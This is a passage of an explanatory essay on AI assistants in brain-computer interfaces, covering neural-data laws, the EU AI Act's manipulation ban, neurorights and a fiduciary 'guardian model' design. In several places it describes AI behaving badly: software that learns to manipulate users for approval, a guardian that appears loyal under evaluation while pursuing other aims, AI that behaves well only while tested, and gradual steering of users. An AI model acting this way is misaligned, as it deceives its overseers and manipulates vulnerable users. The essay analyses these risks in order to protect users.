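The result depends on brain signals shifting $100 from one firm to the other. If they shifted only $20, they would not cover their cost and neither firm would use them. Customers could also change the result by avoiding a company that read their brains for advertisers. Interaxon's quick change of policy suggests that firms care about such embarrassment, though the company changed what it told customers and did not give up training on their data.

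### How much a brain signal would add

Axios' *Brains are the last frontier of privacy* (2019) describes the promise of neuromarketing as understanding consumers better than they understand themselves. In *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (2015), Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues used what viewers said about television advertisements to forecast how well the advertisements would sell products, then tested whether other measurements improved the forecast. Functional MRI improved it most, ahead of EEG, eye tracking and bodily signals such as heart rate.

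In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund real projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the participants' nucleus accumbens predicted which projects would later reach their funding goals on the website, but their choices did not. Yaakub and colleagues stimulated this same reward region with ultrasound.

Both results support the idea that brain activity can contain commercially useful information that people's answers or choices leave out. But an MRI scanner fills a room, and a headband can't record activity that deep nearly as precisely. The researchers also predicted how a whole market would respond, not what would persuade a particular person. Most importantly, they compared brain activity with the answers or choices of a small group in a laboratory. It would be much harder to improve on the years of searches,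 purchases and viewing times that an advertising platform has for each user, and neither experiment shows that a brain signal would add anything to that record.

Anna Wexler, who studies consumer neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to much of the alarm because, she argues, neural data currently reveals little that other data does not. Medical Xpress (2023) published a similar argument, that the privacy risks resemble those of browsing histories, which can already expose highly sensitive facts. Brain activity is also ambiguous without context, since the same surge might mean fear or excitement. Even Rafael Yuste, who co-wrote the review of 30 companies and wants much stronger protection, called many current uses "low level" in an interview with The Record.

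People usually reply that brain signals are involuntary. *Mental privacy* calls neural data uniquely sensitive partly because it can expose subconscious activity that the person may not recognise. Being involuntary makes the data harder to withhold, but not necessarily more informative. A heartbeat is also involuntary, and people unintentionally reveal a lot when they linger over a photograph.

A company could combine brain signals with the data it already has about its users. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* raises the possibility that EEG could improve algorithms that already use browsing histories to target advertisements. Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that adding neural data would be "like giving steroids to the existing data economy". Someone who lingers over a photograph may be fascinated or appalled, and even a crude brain signal could improve predictions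 if it distinguished the two. This is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody appears to have published a test comparing a platform's predictions with and without its users' brain signals.

Wexler's objection is convincing for today's headbands but less so for implants, which record brain activity in far more detail. Someone who cannot move doesn't swipe, walk past shops or pick up a phone, so they leave less of the behavioural data that makes brain signals redundant for other people. Much of what they do online passes through the implant, and its maker might be able to link their brain activity to every message they write. No implant company is known to use such data for advertising, and with so few users it would earn very little from doing so.

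### Other ways to pay

A company that sells a device for a single payment has no direct reason to hold its customer's attention. It profits from persuading people to buy, and supporting the device afterwards is mostly a cost. This arrangement works less well for an implant than for a cane, because an implant may need software updates and replacement parts for decades.

Subscriptions pay for continuing support, and a company that serves its customers badly should lose subscribers. But customers can't easily threaten to leave if cancelling means losing their voice. A streaming service that doubles its price can expect many customers to leave, whereas a woman who speaks through an implant might pay almost anything she could afford. The company could also cite her continued subscription as proof that she is satisfied, even if she has no alternative.

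If an insurer or a public health service pays, the company has to show that the device improves people's lives at a reasonable cost. The user gains a powerful ally that can negotiate prices and demand evidence, but the problem of proxy objectives could return. Suppose an insurer paid for speech implants according to words per minute. The manufacturer could earn more by letting a language model complete more of each sentence, even if this made the words less likely to be the ones the user intended. Paying according to the share of sentences that users confirmed as exactly right would discourage this, but it might favour a slower device over one that users preferred.

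The implant and the assistant may also have different sources of revenue. An insurer could buy the hardware while an AI company provided the assistant for free and earned money from advertising or data. The insurer's careful tests of the implant would then do little to protect users from the AI company's incentives. For now, investors pay for most of this work. Observer reports that Neuralink was valued at $9 billion after its 2025 funding round, when it had a handful of patients. Investors at that valuation presumably expect a much larger market than people with severe paralysis, but it is not yet clear what healthy customers would pay for.

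### When the supplier leaves or changes the terms

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold a retinal implant called the Argus II, which gave blind people a crude form of artificial vision. It stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly ran out of money. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that more than 350 people had received the company's implants. Their systems could keep working, but users might not be able to get them repaired if they failed. These people had made a new sense part of their lives and depended on a company they had no power to keep open, even though it had not manipulated them.

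University trials can create dependence too. J. Galen Buckwalter, who is 70 and almost completely paralysed from the chest down, received six brain chips in January 2024 in a trial run by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. According to Antena 3's *Ale cui sunt gândurile tale?*, which draws on New York Times reporting, he wanted to use recordings of his own neurons in a song for his punk band, but a senior researcher told him he could not have them. The team later sent him a new consent form under which his data would no longer belong to him, and told him not to take part if he had reservations. The trial's rules required surgeons to remove the chips if the researchers excluded him.

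Buckwalter had agreed to a trial that offered him no direct benefit, and researchers need some control over their data. But he calls taking part one of the most satisfying experiences of his life, and if he refused the new terms, he could lose his place in the trial and need another brain operation. A commercial user could face a similar choice if an update introduced advertising or a more intrusive assistant. Nobody could force her to accept the update, but declining it might leave her unable to talk to her family.

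A change of owner could have the same effect. Genser and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 companies they studied warned customers that their data might be transferred in a merger or sale. In the *Science* investigation, more than two thirds of companies explicitly allowed such transfers without users' consent. A person might choose a small company because it sells devices and runs no advertisements, then find that a large advertising company has bought it, along with years of her recordings.

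Tu lists the loss of functions people may depend on among the harms reported in studies of implants, and proposes safety monitoring that continues until a device is no longer used. Planning for the end of use would help people whose supplier went out of business. Someone who disliked a supplier's new terms would also need a practical way to switch to another and keep her settings and synthetic voice. She could replace a headband by buying another one, but changing an implant's supplier might require surgery unless the maker let other companies' software run on the device.

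## Laws and designs meant to protect the user

A user who can't easily leave her supplier has to rely on the law and the device's design for protection. A system that steers its user first records a signal and infers something from it, such as which option she is leaning towards. It then acts on the inference by changing a suggestion, a picture or a stimulation current, and may use her reaction to decide what to do next time. Most laws on neural data (recordings of nervous-system activity and, in some definitions, the inferences drawn from them) cover how the data is recorded and who may have it, while far fewer cover what the system then does to the user.

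### Laws about collecting brain data

Chile and four US states legally protect recordings of nerve activity, Scientific American reported in November 2025. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* lists the states as California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Chile's constitution also protects mental integrity, which could give its courts grounds to act against interference with the mind as well as misuse of data.

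Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany fear that such laws are insufficient because they focus on raw recordings and not on what companies infer by combining recordings with other data. A company could sell the conclusion that someone is depressed or supports a certain party without selling the recording itself, and the buyer could use that conclusion to manipulate that person.

Another gap is that a law governing only the collection and sale of data would not stop the maker of a speech implant from using brain signals to steer its user. The implant can't work without recording her brain, so she will agree to the recording. The maker could then use the same signals to decide which suggested reply to list first, without the data ever leaving the device. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar criticism of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act. This is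 slightly unfair to the GDPR, which also limits the purposes for which companies may use personal data, but a purpose as broad as "improving suggestions" could still allow a lot of steering.

Three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act) in the US Senate in September 2025. The opening of the bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025), warns that companies can use neural data to "shape individual behavior, emotional states, and decision making" in ways that existing laws do not adequately address. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to study the gaps and report within a year, but it would not ban anything. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it as in committee in June 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse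 and have to be reintroduced.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act restricts influence itself. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, and the ban applies only when a case meets all of them. The table applies these conditions to two imaginary devices: the assistant that gets its user accustomed to stock phrases, and a stimulator that a shopping company secretly tunes to make its user more responsive to rewards. The verdicts in the table are interpretations.

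| Condition | Stock-phrase assistant | Secretly tuned stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes, if AI controls the current |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable | Yes |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Hard to show | Probably |
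| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not | Depends on what she loses |

The assistant would probably escape the ban because the ban requires significant harm. Losing one's own turns of phrase is a real loss, but a regulator would struggle to call it significant harm. The European Commission also excludes minor influences, which might rule out an opinion shift as small as the one that biased autocomplete produced. Recital 29, part of the act's explanatory preamble, slightly strengthens the case for covering the assistant because it includes harms that accumulate over time. A neighbouring ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty. It might suit implant users better, since it doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, but it too applies only to significant harm.

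The ban is stronger on intention, because it covers a system's effects as well as its aims. The Commission gives the example of software that learns to manipulate because manipulation earns good feedback, whatever its provider intended. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this behaviour in the laboratory. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. The ban's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept that defence when a company has trained its software to earn good feedback.

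Recital 29 of the EU AI Act mentions machine-brain interfaces because they allow more control over the stimuli a person receives. It exempts lawful medical treatment, for example treatment with the patient's explicit consent, and adds that legitimate advertising is not manipulative in itself. A patient who agrees to closed-loop stimulation for depression therefore rightly falls outside the Act's ban on manipulative AI. The exemption would be harder to apply to an implant that both treated its user and suggested purchases.

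Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, argues that the ban applies to stimulators but not to devices that only read the brain, since reading does not alter behaviour. He therefore finds one of the Commission's examples confusing. In it, people play a game with headgear that detects brain activity, and AI secretly trains their brains to reveal information such as bank details. His distinction works for a hospital scanner but not for a recording BCI with an AI assistant, because the assistant can influence the user's behaviour through the screen.

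According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, but users who don't notice their assistant steering them have no reason to.

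Amendments that took effect in July 2026 kept this ban but delayed other parts of the act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, document their data and provide for human oversight. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which should include many medical implants. They could do more than the ban to catch a slow change in a user, because companies must meet them before anyone proves harm. Implant makers already have to comply with the EU's medical device rules.

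Another ban in force prevents employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Elizalde Carranza thinks brain recordings qualify as biometric data. However, the act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a mining firm may still use headbands to detect tired drivers. It is less clear whether a school could use them to monitor concentration.

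### UNESCO's rules on influence

The most specific rules on influencing users are in a recommendation from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Smedley (2025) reports that it took effect on 12 November 2025. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can use to write their own policies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that, under the recommendation, governments should prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, restrict its use for nudging, and ban the use of neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep.

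The EU ban's main weakness is that it requires proof of significant harm, and a government could adopt these rules without that requirement. But a ban on using neural data for manipulative purposes could have a different weakness if prosecutors had to prove a purpose, because a company could truthfully say it had only told its software to increase approval. The restriction on nudging might work better, since an investigator could check whether brain signals had affected the order of suggestions without having to establish why.

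### Whether the brain needs new rights

In 2017, Ienca and the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste were among those who called for new human rights to protect the mind. Supporters call these "neurorights" and want them to cover mental privacy, personal identity and free will. Yuste's experiments help explain his concern. Elizalde Carranza recounts that Yuste's team trained mice to drink when they saw a certain image, then artificially activated the brain pattern that the image normally triggered. The mice drank as if they had seen it. "We manipulated it like a puppet," Yuste said, adding that scientists might do the same to humans tomorrow. But the team was triggering a response it had trained, which is much easier than giving a person a new desire.

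Farahany focuses on cognitive liberty, which includes a person's right to shape her own mental life. She and her co-authors cite an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant had become part of how she saw herself. When the company that made it collapsed and surgeons removed the device, she described the removal as "taking away a part of me". Rules about who may hold her data would not have helped her. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues want EU law to recognise neurorights and a broader idea they call "identity integrity".

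Elizalde Carranza thinks new rights are probably unnecessary. In UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026), he says existing rights to freedom of thought, privacy and integrity could be enough if courts adapted their interpretation to the technology, and that this would also avoid fragmenting the human rights system. He notes that an advisory body to the UN Human Rights Council sees no evident need for new rights, and that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for them from its website's mission statement.

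Other critics object to singling out brain data at all. Anna Wexler, for example, argues that brain data currently reveals little that other data does not. Even Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that low-resolution EEG may be no more revealing than data the law already covers, so treating all neural data as equally sensitive could hold back research for little benefit.

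The critics are probably right about headbands, but Elizalde Carranza relies heavily on the AI Act, which has large gaps. It excludes military uses and research before a product reaches the market, it protects only people in the EU, and its ban on manipulation requires significant harm. A new right might not fill these gaps either. For gradual influence, the details of the rules matter more than whether the right is new. A constitution can declare the mind inviolable without settling how far a decoder may favour its language model over the user's signal, or who must prove that it went too far.

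### A device with a duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees hold power that their clients can't easily check, so the law treats them as fiduciaries, who must put the client's or patient's interests first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose extending this status to the companies that provide BCIs and building its duties into the AI. They argue that BCI users need this protection because they can't see how the device interpreted their signals, and it may act before they can intervene.

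Their proposal would give providers duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The duty of loyalty forbids a provider to put profit or anyone else's interests above the user's welfare, and requires it to disclose conflicts of interest. The duty of care requires it to test and monitor thoroughly, and to actively support the user's ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality requires it to limit exposure of brain data and share the data only with informed consent. Loyalty adds the most to existing law, because the shopping company that secretly retuned a stimulator would breach this duty even if the user lost only a few dollars.

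A "guardian model", a second AI that checks the first, would apply these duties while the device was running. Suppose a woman with paralysis wants to pick up a glass with a robotic arm. Before she uses the device, its developers turn the duties into rules, such as never exposing her brain data without consent. When she starts to reach, the main model decodes her signals, including activity that occurs before she is aware of an intention, and proposes a movement. The guardian checks the proposal against the rules and approves, blocks or redirects it. It would let the early activity make the arm more responsive, but would not let the arm move until a conscious intention appeared. From time to time, the system would compare its predictions with what she went on to do. If they differed, it would recalibrate and give more weight to her conscious signals.

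Developers would confine the main model to a restricted environment, or sandbox, so it couldn't send data out without authorisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want this isolation to extend to the hardware, because a modern processor can combine parts from several suppliers and a compromised part could leak data or bias the output.

The proposal is a design and includes no test results. The rule about conscious intentions may be the hardest part to build, because no decoder can reliably detect when a person becomes aware of an intention. Engineers could approximate the rule by adding a short delay during which the user could cancel the movement. The delay would remove some of the head start that Nancy Smith's piano gained from early signals.

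A guardian that judged actions one at a time would also miss gradual steering. It would have no reason to block any single stock phrase the assistant offered the woman, since each would be polite, accurate and close to what she meant, but the harm would come from hundreds of such offers.

### Who decides what is good for the user

Under the proposal, developers would write the guardian's rules. Experts such as ethicists, clinicians and lawyers would then reward or penalise its decisions in simulated situations, for instance when someone asks for a user's recordings. The guardian might also learn by observing how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. The proposal doesn't list users among the raters, but it would let them overrule or modify some of the guardian's decisions.

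Training a guardian on experts' approval again raises the problem of proxy objectives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a guardian might learn to appear loyal during evaluation while pursuing something else, and that a company under financial pressure could change the guardian's settings. They therefore want independent bodies, including neuroethics specialists, to review its behaviour, and they call for standard tests and continuous monitoring that regulators can inspect. They also suggest holding neural data in a separate trust with duties to users, not shareholders. Some checks would have to be unannounced because AI systems can learn to recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a danger the Commission's guidelines also mention.

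Even an honest auditor would need a standard for the user's interest, and somebody would have to choose it. A panel of clinicians might sincerely believe that a patient would be better off if she argued less with her brother. A guardian AI trained by that panel could then soften her messages because its training counted this as care.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest two ways to limit a guardian's paternalism. The guardian could warn the user or suggest a safer option without blocking her choice. Or it could pause if she seemed confused or under pressure, explain the risks, and proceed once she showed she understood. Both ideas leave the decision with her, which works well against overprotection, but they do less about preference shift. Warnings did not protect people from biased autocomplete, and a woman whose assistant had already changed what she wanted could understand the explanation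 and still agree.

A record of her values, made before the assistant was switched on, would be a better standard than the experts' opinion. She should be able to revise it, since people change for good reasons, but preferably with the assistant's suggestions turned off. The auditor could then check whether the device was moving her away from values she had stated herself. She, or someone she trusted, should also help choose the auditor, who should not depend on the manufacturer for work.

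### What device makers could build in

Asking a user to confirm each output lets her stop the AI's version before it takes effect, but this is slow. Casey Harrell already reviews his sentences before his device voices them, and a further two-second check on each of the 183,060 he produced would have taken about 100 hours. A faster option is to ask only when the brain signal and the language model point to different outputs. In the invented example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the language model turned all ten of the woman's refusals into "yes". Her brain signal would point to "no" about 30 times, for seven or eight of her refusals and for 22 or 23 questions to which she meant "yes". If she could answer the extra prompts reliably, for instance with her eyes, these 30 prompts would let her correct most of the altered refusals.

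No published trial appears to have tested this rule. Confirmation also protects users better against wrong words than against changed opinions, since biased autocomplete influenced even people who rejected every suggestion.

Adjustable assistance lets the user decide in advance how much the AI may contribute. In the experiment with food-fetching robots, however, participants who had the least help spent far longer giving commands, and most pairs failed to finish, so a low setting is not practical for every task. The experiment also did not measure whether a low setting would have reduced the AI's influence on what people chose. Separate settings for different tasks would let a user accept strong assistance with grasping a cup but little with wording a message. Designers would also need to choose the default carefully, because a user who had grown used to the AI's suggestions might never think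 of reducing them.

Logs can be used to check a device's output afterwards. For each sentence, a log could store how strongly the brain signal supported each candidate wording, how much the language model changed the result, and what the user corrected. For movements, it would have to include brain activity from before the device acted, because the movement itself can alter the recording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that monitoring could detect when software that fills in for failing sensors starts to fabricate data, which may not reflect what the user intended.

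A log of an AI's choices can reveal steering that no single choice would show. Suppose an assistant repeatedly chose between two equally suitable replies and picked the more cheerful one 55 percent of the time. After 100 choices, an auditor would expect 55 cheerful replies instead of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. After 10,000, the auditor would expect 5,500 instead of 5,000, which would almost never happen by chance. The auditor would still have to establish that the replies had been equally suitable. Keeping a log takes the user almost no effort, but it reduces her privacy because it would contain words she nearly said, so she should probably hold it herself and decide who may read it. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a log can expose steering by an AI in an implant.

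Periods without assistance could show whether the AI has changed what its user wants, and might give her a chance to recover her own habits. How much help she loses during these periods depends on what the designers switch off. For the paralysed man in the AI copilot trial, turning everything off would only have shown that he needed the help. A speech device could keep its decoder running and stop only the suggestions and drafts. If the woman in the stock-phrase example then went back to her own phrasing, the assistant had mainly been saving her effort. If she kept using stock phrases, it might have changed her taste or just left her with a habit, and her earlier writing would help to distinguish the two. Clinicians can make a similar comparison by turning deep brain stimulation off, but no trial of an AI assistant in a BCI seems to have included such a comparison.

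Processing signals on the device protects the recordings, because the company doesn't need to receive them. Synchron's brain foundation model, Chiral, uses a form of this called edge computing, in which a computer close to the user processes the signals. This will probably make the system slower or less accurate, since small hardware can't run the largest models. Language models already account for most of the time Harrell's system takes to finalise a sentence.

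Even if a user's data never leaves her device, an assistant could work against her interests by learning which suggestions she accepts and steering her accordingly. Farahany told Scientific American that she now worries "a lot more about what happens on the device". Local processing could even make steering harder to discover, because outside auditors would have nothing to examine unless the user could give them her log.
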